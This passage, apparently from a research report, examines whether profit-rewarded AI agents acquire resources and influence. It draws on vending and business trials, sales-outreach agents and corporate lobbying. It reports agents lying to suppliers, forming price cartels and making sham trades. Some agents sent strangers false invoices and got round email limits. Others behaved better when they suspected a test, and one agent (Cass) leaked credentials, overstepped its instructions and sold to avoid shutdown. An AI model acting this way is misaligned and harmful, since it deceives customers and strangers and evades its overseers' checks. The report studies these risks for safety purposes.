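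The table combines Faisal's figures with the results Andon Labs published for each business. Spending is revenue plus losses and excludes the cost of running the models.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Total spending, out of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $447 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $1,711 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $1,410 |

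Astra came first because it spent the least, though all 15 businesses would have done better by doing nothing. It interpreted the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including some requesting a Santa actor who was available in time.

Fable 5.2 sold energy reports to builders and also sold printed funeral programmes. Its funeral business made two sales for $338 but lost $503, more than any other business in the trial. All 12 sales in the trial came through Google adverts. Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

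In most of the reported behaviour, the agents held back from acquiring resources. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, so it went without accounts it could have used, and it asked for human help 21 times. Fable 5.2, unlike Gemini 4 Neon, refused to enter a false birth date on a form. All three models left most of their money unspent, which looks more like caution than hoarding because they had so few profitable uses for it.

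The rules would have given the agents little reason to acquire resources in any case. The agents were not allowed to approach strangers, so a list of contacts was almost worthless to them, and 77 hours left little time for any investment to pay off. The Bottleneck Labs trial also involved real money but did not ban outreach, and its agents collected addresses and sent strangers false invoices. The two trials used different models, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

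### Whether misconduct paid

A single lie can be profitable. When the new supplier matched the price Opus 5.5 had invented, the model paid 35 cents less per soda than before. On 4,000 sodas that would save $1,400, about 15% of its average final balance, though it might have got some of that discount by bargaining honestly.

Comparisons between models don't show that dishonest ones earn more. GPT-6 Astra had the highest solo balance and didn't lie, while Opus 5.5 lied and earned less than Opus 5. Fable 5 proposed every cartel in its five Arena runs but finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 also beat Claude Opus 4.7 with "clean tactics", while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. However, GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and won three of its four Arena games.

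These models differ in skill as well as honesty, so the rankings can't show whether misconduct raises profit. A good negotiator that lies may beat a poor one that doesn't, but it might have won without lying. The right comparison is between the same model with and without the misconduct. The coffee simulation came closer to that, because an audit warning stopped the agents' sham trades and their revenue then halved. GPT-6 Astra had proposed those trades when given a very high revenue target, so its clean record running a vending machine may be partly because it could do that task well honestly.

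Li and colleagues found that 12 models made an average profit of $1,447 in the Arena, compared with $3,076 when the same models ran a machine alone. Competition evidently reduced their profits by more than collusion increased them.

Whether misconduct raises profit would matter much more in training, where the updates would reinforce false quotes that lowered costs. This could happen even when an honest model tops the leaderboard, because training compares a model's attempts with each other, not with those of a more skilful rival.

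### Knowing that the shop isn't real

Many of the models realise they are in a simulation, which can make their behaviour worse or better. Fable 5 considered leaving a refund unpaid because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". In one run it called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then considered passing off a similar agreement as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easy an act is to detect rather than how much harm it would do.

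According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Fable 5.2 recognised that it was being tested. It recalled from a paper on Vending-Bench that each product had a reference price and a fixed sensitivity to price changes. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and it treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and came 12th. Some of its suspicions were right, since the designers had included dishonest suppliers and sudden bankruptcies. But its low score is a poor guide to how well it would run a shop it believed was real.

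Tests can also understate misconduct when an agent suspects it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a programming task stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task unrelated to business, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

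Anthropic's audits found that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse. Results can also differ sharply between tests. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models, and within days Andon Labs published its account of the model breaking truces and inventing quotes.

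Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubts it is safe to assume that models misbehave only because they know nobody can get hurt. In remarks that TechFeed summarises, he argued that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can tell a simulated business from a real one as reliably. A model that suspects a test whenever a supplier goes bankrupt could do the same in a real shop, and then decide that a real customer's refund doesn't matter.

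## Sales and outreach agents measured on meetings and pipeline

Sales agents already deal with real people. Nooks' *Revenue infrastructure for reps and agents* puts the number of sales teams that use the company's platform, with agents that dial and send follow-up messages, at more than 2,000. Dynamic Business' *The complete guide to AI SDRs and automated outreach tools* describes the most independent products as handling the whole job with little human oversight. They find prospects, write to them, deal with replies and objections, and book meetings. (SDR stands for sales development representative, the junior employee who usually does this.)

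*AgentSDR for multi-channel sales outreach* (Foroudian, 2026) describes one such tool. AgentSDR keeps all its prospects in a single database and contacts them by email, LinkedIn and WhatsApp. It sends each prospect a first message and several follow-ups, automatically filling in names and varying the wording. It limits how many emails each mailbox sends per day and rotates between mailboxes. It sorts replies into categories such as "Interested" and "Not Interested", then drafts answers for a person to approve.

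Firms usually judge this work by the number of meetings booked or by pipeline, the estimated value of open deals. Ten open deals of $20,000 each make a pipeline of $200,000, or $50,000 if the firm multiplies each deal by a 25% chance of closing. Both totals depend on someone's judgement of how the deals are going. In AgentSDR, the AI can move a deal forward without approval when it is confident, but a person must review any move backward. An agent rewarded on pipeline could exploit this by judging every deal optimistically.

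### Which systems learn from results

An outreach agent can do all this without learning from its results. AgentSDR drafts its replies from the firm's own notes on common questions, objections and prices. *How I built an AI prospecting agent on Temporal* describes Kepler, which Long built for a software company's sales staff. Kepler looks for signs that a firm might buy, checks the contacts and drafts messages that people edit and send. These systems work from goals given in their prompts. There is little public evidence that vendors update their outreach agents' weights based on meetings or pipeline. A manager who reads the statistics and keeps the message with the most replies is also selecting for results, but this doesn't change the model.

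Training on results is better documented in advertising. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023), a survey, traces it to 2019, when researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to write adverts with a high predicted click-through rate. A later Meta system, described by Jiang and colleagues, learned from real clicks and raised the click-through rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, or two more clicks per thousand views. But Meta trained the model in a single round on past adverts, so it never learned from how its own adverts performed. Advertisers also chose which suggestions to use. They created 18.5% more variations of their adverts with the trained model, which suggests they liked its writing.

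Meta rewarded its model on a rate, clicks per view, so the model couldn't raise its score by showing adverts to more people. An agent rewarded on the number of meetings it books could raise its score by contacting more people. Jiang and colleagues suggest also using their method for personalised email campaigns, where the choice between a rate and a count would matter a great deal.

### When more email is cheaper than better email

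Suppose an agent sends 10,000 messages a month, 2% of recipients reply, and a quarter of the replies become meetings. It books 50 meetings. In general,

meetings = N × r × q

where N is the number of messages, r is the reply rate and q is the share of replies that become meetings. Raising any one of the three by 10% adds five meetings, so the agent should work on whichever is cheapest to raise. If training improved its reply rate by 6.7%, as it improved Meta's click-through rate, the agent would book about 53 meetings. Sending another 670 messages would have the same effect.

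To send 10,000 more messages, the agent needs more addresses and more mailboxes. Assume that each address costs 2 cents, about what Charlie Javice paid for student data, and that writing each message costs 1 cent. If a mailbox can send 1,000 messages a month, the agent needs ten more at $5 each, and perhaps five more domains (the part of an email address after the @) at $1 each, for a total of $355. Alternatively, it could spend an extra 10 cents researching each of its original recipients, which might raise the reply rate from 2% to 3%.

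| What the agent adds | Monthly cost | Extra meetings | Cost per extra meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 messages to equally good prospects | $355 | 50 | $7.10 |
| Research on the original 10,000 prospects | $1,000 | 25 | $40 |
| 10,000 messages to poor prospects, of whom 0.2% reply | $355 | 5 | $71 |

With these invented prices, volume is cheaper until the reply rate among new prospects falls below about 0.36%. A firm selling scanners to 300 hospitals would reach that point almost immediately, while one selling accounting software to small businesses might not reach it for years.

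Sending more messages can be profitable even if reply rates fall sharply. KampaignLab's *AI Agents Are Doing Outreach* (2026), a marketing blog and so a weak source, reports 6.4 times the volume and a 38% fall in reply rates. In the example, that would mean 64,000 messages, a reply rate of 1.24% and 198 meetings, nearly four times as many as before. But it also reports that 40% to 60% of pilots with AI sales agents shut down within 90 days, so extra replies evidently don't always satisfy the owner.

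The metric therefore gives an agent reason to acquire addresses, mailboxes and domains, which vendors sell ready-made. *AI Sales Outreach & Cold Email Platform* (2024), the website of the vendor Reply.io, offers an AI sales agent with more than a billion contacts and the infrastructure to send email. Acquiring these resources doesn't look like a bid for power. It would also usually pass the excess test, because an agent needs at least 20 mailboxes to send 20,000 messages, and an open-ended objective doesn't limit how many messages it sends.

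The count also leaves out everyone who doesn't want a meeting. If each of the 9,800 people who don't reply spends five seconds on the message, they lose almost 14 hours in total. This doesn't affect the agent's score unless the annoyance leads to a penalty under spam laws or a ban from an email provider.

### 2,797 emails and no customers

In a trial Bottleneck Labs published in September 2026, seven agents had 72 hours and instructions to make as much money as they could. Each had $300, a computer, an email address, a bank account and a way to take card payments. The short deadline gave them good reason to try high-volume outreach.

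Grok 4.5 decided to sell CV rewrites. It emailed the job seekers whose addresses it had collected, including 373 from a single thread, to offer a free CV check and a paid rewrite. One recipient complained publicly that the emails arrived about three times a day.

Qwen 3.8 offered to audit public software projects. It sent the owners free reports until it reached its email provider's limit, then paid for a second provider and sent another 113 messages before that one temporarily blocked it too. It then used Stripe, a payments company that emails invoices to customers, to send 50 invoices for between $49 and $599. They totaled $12,350, for audits that nobody had ordered and that Qwen had not done. Qwen considered in its reasoning whether this was too aggressive, but concluded that an invoice was "a legitimate sales action". Grok found the same workaround when it reached its own email limit,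 and billed people a total of $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and voided all the invoices.

Qwen's purchase of a second email service fits the budget argument closely. Qwen used the new account immediately and kept nothing in reserve, so this is evidence that agents will acquire access when they need it, but not that they will hoard it. Sending the invoices was worse because it meant using a billing system to get around limits that exist partly to protect recipients.

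The agents performed poorly in the trial. They made 27,053 tool calls and sent 2,797 emails, but their websites had 11 genuine visitors and no customers. The only revenue was $5 that Grok paid itself. The agents spent about $360 of their $2,100, and running the models cost around $2,800 more. Almost all of them were asleep most of the time, and one, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

At the rates in the funnel example, 2,797 messages would have produced about 14 meetings. If every message had been a pitch to a different person, zero sales would suggest a success rate below about one in 900. The agents could build a website, find addresses and switch providers, but they were poor at finding something that strangers wanted to buy. Cold email may have been part of the problem, since the 12 sales in Andon Labs' later trial all came through adverts.

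The lack of revenue is only slightly reassuring about conduct. The average invoice was for $247, and if one recipient in 50 had paid, Qwen would have earned more than the other six agents combined. Training on revenue would then have favoured sending more invoices.

### Selling to stay switched on

Some agents now try to sell services to pay for their own computing. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes iLands, a platform where people set up agents that offer small services by email. The agents offered, for example, to fact-check an article for $20 and to describe footage from exposed surveillance cameras. Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who works on AI consciousness, received about 40 emails from them in a week, most asking for a donation or paid work.

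The platform's founder, Kaixin Tang, said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails to Sebo. If that is right, many agents independently decided that he was a promising prospect. One polite email from each would be a minor nuisance, but no agent had reason to track the others' messages. iLands has since added an unsubscribe link and is looking at ways to prevent duplicates. The emails are weak evidence that agents value their own survival, because the platform made their access to computing depend on their earnings.

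The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis gave an agent called Cass email, social media accounts and a payment card, and it designed a mug and opened an online shop. According to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026), they then threatened to switch Cass off and erase its memory unless it made a sale by 9 a.m. Cass pitched the mug to the Science Museum in London, posted on social media and told a newspaper's technology editor about its deadline, but it sold nothing.

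Human Resources Director is a trade publication, but its account draws on Fry's video, and Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly* reports the same main events. The experiment had only one agent and no comparison without the threat, so it can't show how much of the frantic selling the threat caused. Cass had exceeded its instructions before the threat. When Fry asked it to report a pothole, it also wrote to her member of Parliament and signed her name.

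In another part of the experiment, Fry posed as an engineer named George and told Cass that it would lose its memory unless it disclosed everything it knew. Cass gave "George" its passwords and access keys, then published them on a public website. Someone who deceives an agent may therefore gain access to the accounts it has collected.

### Whether persuading someone counts as influence

Cass was bad at selling, but language models can be very persuasive once someone is willing to talk. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional fundraisers. Each chatted by text with people who could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The model followed an instruction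 to give concrete facts about what donations achieve and was not trained on how much people gave.

Volume also mattered in related experiments on political opinions, where the AI wrote 294 words per message and elite debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. The number of factual claims best predicted persuasion, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Training a model on sales would therefore do little to favor accurate claims over inaccurate ones, which fits the rise in deception that El and Zou found.

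The donation result applies less to cold outreach, because the participants had agreed to take part in a study and typically chatted for ten minutes. Most people who receive an unsolicited email never start a conversation with the sender. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that in large-scale persuasion, the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

Influence-seeking means gaining an ability, whereas persuading someone to donate 21 pence uses an ability the model already has and doesn't necessarily add to it. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new chance to donate and could no longer detect any effect of the original chat. The political conversations had a more lasting effect, but it had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 after a median of ten months.

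Persuasion adds to an agent's influence when it leaves the agent with something it can use again, such as a customer who trusts it or a person willing to act for it. In Bottleneck Labs' earlier trial with a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol got permission by email from Jeffrey Roberts, the founder of a forum for people with irritable bowel syndrome, to promote a health app there. When an anti-bot check blocked the agent, it asked Roberts to post the message instead, and he did. This was a small favour, but an agent with hundreds of such contacts could get past many barriers that would stop it if it acted alone.

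An agent that only books meetings keeps little of this influence, because a human salesperson takes over the relationship. If the agent also answers the customer's questions, manages the account and negotiates renewals, each sale can add another customer who depends on it, even if all its messages are honest.

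## Corporate lobbying and regulatory capture as a precedent

Companies are the closest existing thing to an agent rewarded on profit, because investors reward them for making money and always prefer more of it. If open-ended economic rewards generally lead to influence-seeking, that behavior should be visible in how companies deal with governments, where a single rule can be worth billions of dollars. A company that gets a law changed can affect a whole market at once, whereas a sales agent gains influence over customers one at a time.

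### How industries acquire regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, in something like a market. He disputed the idea that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. Industries want four things from the state: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and fixed prices. Political parties can supply all four in return for the votes and money they need. Economists now call the result regulatory capture, although, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Stigler's article never used the phrase.

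His main example was the US quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. By his figures, $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry as the quota, but refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm that entered the business.

Voters put up with this because the loss is spread across many people. A $5 billion loss shared by roughly 200 million Americans comes to $25 each, which is too little to make most people study oil quotas. If 100 companies shared a gain of $2.5 billion, each would get $25 million and have a strong reason to hire lobbyists to persuade legislators and officials.

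Stigler tested the theory on truck weight limits from the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with trains. Nationally, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks and where trains mostly carried freight over long distances, so that trucks threatened them less. Limits were also looser where roads were better, so the public interest may have influenced them too. A second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbering and dentistry, supported the theory only weakly.

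### Why capture is partial

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, showed why an industry shouldn't expect to get everything it wants. In his model, a regulator sets a price p to win the largest possible majority, M. Higher profits win support from producers, and higher prices lose support from consumers. If f(p) is the industry's profit at price p, the best price for the regulator satisfies

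(support gained per dollar of profit) × f′(p) = support lost per dollar of price

Profit peaks at the monopoly price, so f′(p) is zero there. The left side is then zero while the right side is positive, so the regulator gains by lowering the price.

Suppose a product costs $20 to make, and customers buy 100,000 units minus 1,000 for every dollar of the price. A monopolist would charge $60, sell 40,000 units and make $1.6 million. Lowering the price to $58 costs the industry only $4,000 but saves its existing customers $80,000. A regulator who needs any votes from customers will make that cut. Each further $2 cut costs the industry more than the one before, so the regulator stops somewhere above the competitive price.

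The model doesn't show how far below the monopoly level the regulator will set the price, and Peltzman acknowledged that the gap could be trivial. But the restraint comes from voters, so it doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI agent does the lobbying.

Market discipline weakens as firms grow, according to the economist Luigi Zingales. His *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017) argues that market power gives a firm both more ability and more need to gain political power. He called the result a "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that ruled Florence, in which money buys political power and political power makes more money. Suppose a campaign that costs $1 million would secure a rule worth $10 million to an industry. A firm with 5% of the market would gain only $500,000, so it won't pay for the campaign alone, but a firm with 60% would gain $6 million, so it will.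 If the rule also keeps out new competitors, the firm's share may grow, making the next campaign worth even more to it. Market discipline could fail in this way for a business agent that starts out small and restrained.

### What a dollar of lobbying buys

The best-known estimate of the return on lobbying comes from a US tax holiday. American companies could put off paying tax on foreign profits until they brought the money home. A 2004 law let them bring it home once at a tax rate of at most 5.25%, instead of 35%. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) found that firms lobbying for this provision saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying. The ratio comes from 93 large firms that spent $283 million and saved more than $62 billion, according to figures quoted in Tax Research UK's *22,000%*.

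The ratio is an average for a campaign that succeeded, and it can be far higher than the return on the next dollar. Suppose a tax break is worth $220 million to a firm that spends $1 million lobbying for it. If the break passes, each dollar seems to have returned $220. But if the break had a 40% chance of passing without the firm's money and a 50% chance with it, the $1 million bought ten percentage points, worth $22 million on average. If a second million would raise the chance only to 50.5%, it would be worth $1.1 million, barely more than its cost. An agent that relied on the average would keep spending long after additional lobbying was worth less than it cost.

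Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, tried to estimate the return on additional lobbying by looking at how much firms increased their lobbying in 2003–2004 over the previous two years. Firms with more foreign profits had more reason to lobby, which could make lobbying look more effective than it was. To address this, they used the politics of the member of Congress who had historically received the most money from each firm, on the theory that a firm with a conservative ally needs to lobby less for a tax cut. For the median firm, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with $32.35 million in tax savings, about a seventh of the earlier figure.

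This method is meant to give an upper bound. Even so, the estimate is hard to interpret as the value of an extra dollar of lobbying, because the tax break applied to every eligible firm whether it had lobbied or not. The firms were also lucky with their timing. There had been little chance of a corporate tax cut until a trade ruling forced Congress to scrap an export subsidy, which freed about $50 billion for other uses.

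Another estimate seems too large. *Lobbying and Taxes*, which covers all US firms with public accounts, associates a 1% increase in lobbying with a tax rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower the next year. If that held for larger changes, a firm that lobbied 20% more could cut its tax rate by at least ten percentage points.

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, tracked 538 energy policies that came before Congress in 2007 and 2008, including both the 45 that became law and those that did not. She modelled lobbying as a contest between four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables), each choosing how much to spend for or against a policy. On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing by only 0.05 percentage points. It was still profitable, with an average net return of $1.37 to $1.52 per dollar, because a typical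 policy was worth more than $500 million to a coalition.

The table applies her estimates to a policy that would gain or cost a coalition $500 million, assuming that nobody else lobbies and that the starting odds leave the most room for change.

| Spending | Increase in the chance of passing, if the coalition supports the policy | Value of that increase | Reduction in the chance, if it opposes the policy | Value of that reduction |
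|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 points | $25,000 | 0.12 points | $600,000 |
| $66,000 | 0.017 points | $85,000 | 0.40 points | $2.0 million |
| $3 million | 0.050 points | $250,000 | 1.19 points | $6.0 million |

The first $1,000 returns 25 times its cost for a supporter and 600 times its cost for an opponent. A supporter who spent $3 million would lose most of the money, while an opponent who went from $66,000 to $3 million would get back about $1.35 per additional dollar. The $1.35 estimate is very uncertain and consistent with no effect, and the opponents' advantage disappears under a different version of the model.

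Kang couldn't observe what each coalition spent on each policy, so she inferred it by assuming that coalitions spend until the last dollar returns exactly one dollar. Her study therefore can't show whether firms lobby too little. It also takes the list of policies as given, although lobbyists may help decide which proposals reach Congress, as she points out in her summary for the London School of Economics, *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*. The same summary shows how misleading simple ratios can be. The policies were worth over $400 billion to the major oil companies, which spent $160 million, a ratio of $2,500 per dollar.

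Economists agree more about whether firms gain from political activity than about how much that activity distorts policy. *The Market for Political Influence*, a working paper, describes private gains such as higher share prices and more government contracts as well documented, but finds no credible answers yet on what those gains cost the economy. Bombardini and Trebbi, in *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, also list the overall harm from lobbying among the main open questions.

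### Why companies don't spend more

If political influence were as cheap as the highest estimates imply, companies should be spending heavily on it. The economist Gordon Tullock asked in 1972 why they weren't, and Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) found the same puzzle 30 years later in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*. Candidates, parties and other organisations raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, while the federal government spent $2 trillion that year. The sugar industry gave $192,000 in 1985 and kept a subsidy worth over $5 billion across five years. Yet 40% of the 500 largest US companies had no political action committee (PAC), a fund through which their managers can donate to candidates. Only 4% of PAC donations to congressional candidates came close to the legal limit of $10,000.

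One explanation is that donations buy very little influence. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 studies of how PAC money affects votes in Congress. In three out of four tests, the money had either no statistically significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. In their own analysis, changes in donations to a member of Congress had no detectable effect on how that member voted. They conclude that most political giving resembles charitable giving, and that people donate because they care about politics or enjoy taking part.

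This evidence concerns donations, but in 1997–98 interest groups spent about ten times as much on lobbying as they gave through PACs. The small size of donations is therefore a poor guide to how much influence companies seek by other means. The figures also predate the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which allowed companies to spend unlimited sums on independent political advertising.

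Most companies that benefited from the tax holiday don't seem to have spent much on lobbying for it, though. According to *Tax lobbying provides 22,000 percent return to multinational firms, KU researchers find* (2009), 843 firms brought home more than $312 billion. If the 93 firms behind the $220 ratio saved the full difference in tax rates, they brought home about $210 billion of this. The other 750 then saved up to $30 billion in tax on the rest, and at most a few of them can have spent much on lobbying.

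Companies therefore don't seek political influence without limit. Many seek none, and those that do have reason to stop when the next dollar buys too little. But some of the influence they hold would fail the reserve test, because they keep it for uses nobody has specified yet. Chen and colleagues studied firms with at least five years of political activity before 2003, because such firms were more likely to have the long-term relationships needed to get a law passed. These firms had built contacts in Congress before anyone knew that $50 billion would become available, and could use those contacts when it did.

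### Whether an AI agent would be more or less restrained

Lobbying has fixed costs, since a firm needs people who understand the rules and know the officials. De Figueiredo and Cameron (2006) found in *Endogenous Cost Lobbying* that interest groups increasingly drop out as costs rise, and Stigler thought the smallest industries were effectively shut out of politics. These costs would restrain an AI agent less. A bakery wouldn't hire a lobbyist for $100,000 to win a change in packaging rules worth $50,000, but an agent might read the draft rules and write to the regulator for $50. Getting a meeting with a legislator would still be hard. Cheap lobbying would also help opponents. Stigler expected politics to reflect weak preferences better if citizens could inform themselves and express their views at lower cost, and someone who loses $25 a year to an oil quota could have an agent object for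 a few cents.

Free-riding limits lobbying because each firm would rather let others pay to win a rule that helps them all. An agent rewarded on its own firm's profit has the same incentive. If its reward depends on beating rivals, as in some vending contests, it has even less reason to lobby for a tax cut that its rivals would also receive. But agents may find it easier to coordinate, because they can negotiate with each other quickly and cheaply and many firms may use the same model. In the pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues, two similar, patient models kept prices high, while groups of five sellers mostly failed to. So free-riding would probably restrain agents less than it restrains firms now in an industry with a few similar firms, and about as much in a crowded one.

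Managers' own interests can raise or lower a company's political spending. Ansolabehere and colleagues suggest that some executives may value belonging to the Washington establishment, which would lead them to spend more on politics than profit justifies. An agent trained on profit would cut that extra spending. But managers may also turn down a profitable campaign because they find it shameful or don't want the trouble. An agent has no career or friends to protect, so it would be less restrained in such cases unless its earlier training in honesty survived the profit training.

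The law restrains an agent more than a company. A company can own property, sign contracts, hire lobbyists and keep its political contacts for decades, even as its staff change. An agent needs a principal to do these things, though a principal who would gain $6 million from a new rule may be willing to let it act in the company's name. Giving AI-run companies legal personality, as Arbel and colleagues propose, would remove much of this restraint.

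Fear of exposure is harder to judge. US lobbyists have to report their clients, their spending and the bills they work on, and investors seem to think such rules matter. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* found that when Congress tightened the rules in 2007, shares of the heaviest lobbying firms fell by 0.7% to 1.4% relative to what the authors expected. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $70 million to $140 million. An agent can take a likely penalty into account even though it can't feel embarrassed, as the coffee roasters did when they ended their sham trades after a warning about an audit. Its emails and notes may also leave a fuller record than lobbyists' conversations over dinner. But a trained agent whose scoring ends after 90 days has no incentive to avoid a scandal that would take two years to emerge.

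Even where AI agents and companies are alike, we can't isolate the effect of rewarding profit from the record of companies, because people and laws also shape what companies do. US presidential campaigns in the 1880s and 1890s spent about three times as much, relative to national income, as typical campaigns since. Spending fell after the introduction of the secret ballot, civil service reform and limits on campaign money. Companies sought profit both before and after these reforms, so the reforms probably caused much of the drop.

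Organisations that don't pursue profit seek influence too. In the 2000 elections, the average donation from a labour union's PAC was about $2,200, compared with $1,400 from a company's. This fits the instrumental convergence thesis, since unions and companies want different things and both find political influence useful. So replacing an agent's profit reward with a worthier goal wouldn't necessarily stop it from lobbying.

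## Whether training on business success produces narrow tactics or a general disposition

Training an agent on revenue might teach it only narrow tactics, which it uses in situations like those in training, or it might produce a general disposition to acquire resources. With such a disposition, an agent trained to run a shop would also gather accounts and contacts when its owner asks it to proofread a report. The record of companies can't show how a profit reward changes a model's weights, and no published experiment seems to have compared these possibilities directly. The closest evidence comes from a change that Anthropic made between two versions of Claude.

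### A model with business training and one without

In the system card (a technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic wrote that the previous version, Opus 4.7, "had training that focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". The company found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", so it left the training out of Opus 4.8.

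Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compared the two models in vending simulations. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than Opus 4.7 and other earlier models, and the testers found none of the lies about refunds or attempts to control a rival's supplies that they had reported before. Opus 4.8 also ran the business worse, sending about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, accepting supplier prices about twice as high, and often leaving its machine mostly empty.

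Anthropic removed practice at business and practice against adversarial agents at the same time, so it's unclear whether the business training taught Opus 4.7 both its skill and its misconduct. Practice against adversarial agents teaches a model to expect lies, which would help it spot a fraudulent wholesaler but might also make it more likely to lie first. Practice at business might encourage dishonesty by rewarding hard bargaining. Anthropic would have to test a version that lacked only one kind of training to find out which was responsible.

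Anthropic also didn't disclose what the training rewarded. If a rater scored how well the model negotiated, we can learn little from this case about outcome rewards. The two versions probably differ in other ways. Opus 4.6 had misbehaved much as Opus 4.7 did, but it isn't clear whether Opus 4.6 had the same business training.

The drop in profit is a poor measure of what Opus 4.8 lost, because it depends heavily on how much the models reasoned before acting:

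| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7's final balance | Opus 4.8's final balance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 | −73% |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | −27% |

At the "Max" setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it filled its working memory faster and had to condense its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that this made it lose information. If so, much of the 73% gap is unrelated to honesty or business training.

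### Whether the dishonesty had spread

If Opus 4.7's business training had changed its general character, removing that training should have improved its behaviour elsewhere too. Some of Anthropic's tests fit this. In one, models answered questions about deliberately misleading code. Opus 4.7 cut corners and gave a wrong answer 25% of the time, while Opus 4.8 never did. Opus 4.8 was also much better at admitting when it didn't know how to use an unfamiliar tool. But Anthropic also uses other training to make its models honest, and improvements in that training could explain both results.

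The UK government's AI Security Institute found no such difference in its tests. When it gave both models AI safety research to do, neither attempted sabotage on its own. When the testers inserted the start of a sabotage attempt into the model's history, Opus 4.8 continued it 1% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did, a gap that could easily be due to chance. These results give no sign that business training had made Opus 4.7 more willing to undermine its developer. None of these tests measured whether a model gathers money or accounts it doesn't need.

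The reasons Opus 4.8 gave for behaving well are less encouraging. In one run, it considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, then agreed to raise its main drink prices by about 34%. In another, it declined to collude because it was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs thinks it usually refused to avoid the consequences, whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had cited ethics. A model's stated reasons are imperfect evidence of why it acts, but an agent that behaves well only to avoid punishment may stop when it doesn't expect to get caught.

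The improvement also didn't last. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs described the newly released Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models, and Opus 5 later colluded in every Arena game. The reason for the change isn't public. Some form of business training may have returned, since Anthropic had said it was working on new training to improve business skills while keeping the model ethical.

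*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises Anthropic for paying too little attention to Opus 4.8's weaker resistance to attacks when it operates a computer. In the next Opus model, Opus 5, the share of such attacks that succeeded without extra safeguards fell from 7.1% to 0.5%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Opus 5 therefore resisted adversaries better and colluded more, as one would expect if Anthropic had restored something like the old training. This is only a hint, because resisting hidden instructions on a web page is a different skill from spotting a dishonest wholesaler, and Anthropic could have taught it separately.

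Opus 5 provides the best evidence here for narrow tactics. It formed cartels when it ran a vending machine, but Anthropic rated it the company's most aligned model yet on an automated audit that covers many kinds of situations. A general disposition to exploit people should have left some trace in that audit.

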